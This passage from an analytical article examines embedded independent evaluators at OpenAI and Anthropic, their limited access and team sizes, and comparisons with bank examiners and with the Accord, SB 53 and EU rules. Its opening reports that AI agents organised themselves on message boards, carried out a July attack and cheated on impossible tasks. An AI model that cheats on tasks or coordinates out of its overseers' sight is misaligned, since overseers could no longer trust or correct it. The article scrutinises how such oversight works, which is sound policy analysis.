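METR had already worked inside OpenAI once, when two of its employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the July attack. Mother Jones reports that they initially had only two days on site and that OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

The three investigators had at most 18 working days on site between them. If they had read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves, working eight-hour days, they would have had less than seven minutes for each. AI agents did much of the reading instead, and according to the investigators' report, these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later added that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also wrote that there are not yet good ways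 to understand what many agents are doing together.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, dismisses the result as not exactly a complete study. That is fair, but most of what outsiders know about how the agents organised themselves, including the link between impossible tasks and cheating, comes from this investigation. Even a short visit by people who can read the transcripts is therefore far more useful than no visit.

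More time would have let the investigators read more transcripts themselves and check more of the AI agents' summaries. Apollo's six evaluators will have about 500 working days between them over four months, nearly 30 times as many as the investigators had. But because the investigators had hardly any records from before 7 July, another month would not have shown them why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

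### What critics want changed

Most of the criticism of the November agreements concerns contact with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve the company before the conversation gets substantive. An unapproved engineer therefore can't tell them about a missed alert privately. After the October dismissals, many employees may decide to keep quiet.

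Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. There is a reasonable case for this rule, because an employee may be mistaken. But it also lets OpenAI hold back an uncomfortable statement by declining to confirm it. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined. OpenAI replied to NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that there is a process for getting such confirmations.

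According to Von Arx, none of the four has access to the company's internal Slack messages. Old messages could show, for example, how many people at OpenAI knew about the agents' message boards before the July attack. But they also contain personal remarks, legal advice and details of unreleased products, so unrestricted access is a lot to ask. A search for messages about a particular incident would be a smaller request.

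METR's assessment will also be less expansive than the one it proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Mother Jones found. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, argued that embedded auditing works only if evaluators have an employee's access, rather than being hired for a specific job. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

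OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Starting with limited access is sensible because a leak of model parameters would be irreversible. But Anthropic gave METR much wider access a month earlier without an industry standard. At least a partial standard also exists in AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions. The lack of standards may explain why the terms differ between evaluators, but it doesn't explain why all of them fall short of what Altman promised.

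Even with full access, there would be too few evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. They will receive as much material as employees do while also designing their own tests, so they will spend most of their time keeping up. Hiring more is difficult because few people have the skills. According to Apollo Research, outsiders can't learn to assess training runs without access to them, but developers hesitate to give access to people who haven't learned. The same evaluators therefore keep appearing. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any blind spot it has may affect both companies' evaluations.

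### What bank examiners show about staying too long

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. The company concedes that the comparison isn't perfect, but banking offers decades of evidence on what happens when the people checking a company work close to it.

Some evidence from bank supervision is encouraging. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), Gopalan, Kalda and Manela found that after a regulator closed a field office, the nearby American banks it supervised paid out cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and became more likely to fail than similar banks in the same area. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser found that banks that received more attention from supervisors had less risky loans and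 steadier results than similar banks that received less, and did not grow more slowly or earn less. Neither study tests the effect of placing examiners inside the bank, but both suggest that close, attentive supervisors reduce risk.

Examiners can also come to depend on the bank they supervise. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), based on interviews with staff, described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. Examiners needed information from the banks, so they tended to stay on good terms with them. One interviewee said they had seen examiners begin to side with the bank within three weeks.

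Having many evaluators doesn't prevent this. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders at the bank lost at least $6.2 billion. A Senate subcommittee's report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), found that the OCC had failed to investigate repeated breaches of risk limits and hadn't noticed when the bank left the trading unit's results out of routine reports. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees, or 4,000 per examiner, while Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at a time in August, or 5,000 per METR evaluator. Krell is right that six is a small team, but the OCC's examiners mainly needed to notice that the unit's results were missing.

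An embedded evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. Transluce isn't accepting payment, but it intends to carry out a fuller assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, and the two organisations haven't settled the details. It will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second assessment. This doesn't mean Transluce will soften its findings. Bank examiners don't face this problem in the same form, because a bank can't end its examination.

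Bank examiners can also demand documents by law, and banks don't choose their examiners. But examiners' reports are normally confidential, so they rely on their legal powers to get banks to change. Embedded evaluators have no such powers and influence a company mainly through what they publish or through its board. Redactions therefore weaken embedded evaluators far more than confidentiality weakens bank examiners.

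Banking also has rules to keep examiners from getting too close to the banks they supervise. The OCC usually moves the head examiner at a large bank after about five years, and federal law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving the agency before they can work for a bank they recently examined. AI evaluators could adopt a similar waiting period, which would matter because evaluators and developers compete for the same researchers. Apollo Research already bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but that rule doesn't cover evaluators who hope to work there later.

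Frequent rotation means evaluators spend more of their time learning the company's systems. If that takes two months, it fills half of a four-month stay but only a twelfth of a two-year one. Replacing one or two members of a team at a time would keep most of the knowledge while bringing in people who haven't yet made friends at the company. Someone outside the host company should also read the team's reasoning. This is difficult at Anthropic, where even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. The restriction protects secrets, but it also excludes the colleagues most likely to notice that the team has become too sympathetic to the company.

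### What the Accord and the law require

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord. Anthropic also mentions the Accord in announcing METR's much wider access, so companies can evidently count very different arrangements towards the same pledge. thezvi notes that OpenAI cited the Accord but left out Altman's stronger promise of 12 September, and hopes that the pilots will still lead to what Altman promised.

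California's SB 53 is binding but requires less on this point. A large developer must describe in its published framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though it can comply by reporting that they weren't. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the law.

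The EU's code of practice goes further by having signatories agree to let qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, companies may have good grounds to use the second exception. The code also doesn't require signatories to let evaluators work inside the company.

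Under all three, the developer still chooses its evaluator and negotiates the terms. A regulator could choose the evaluators without employing them, by assigning them from an approved list and paying them from a fund that every large developer contributes to. An evaluator who published an unwelcome report about a company would then not depend on that company for the next contract.
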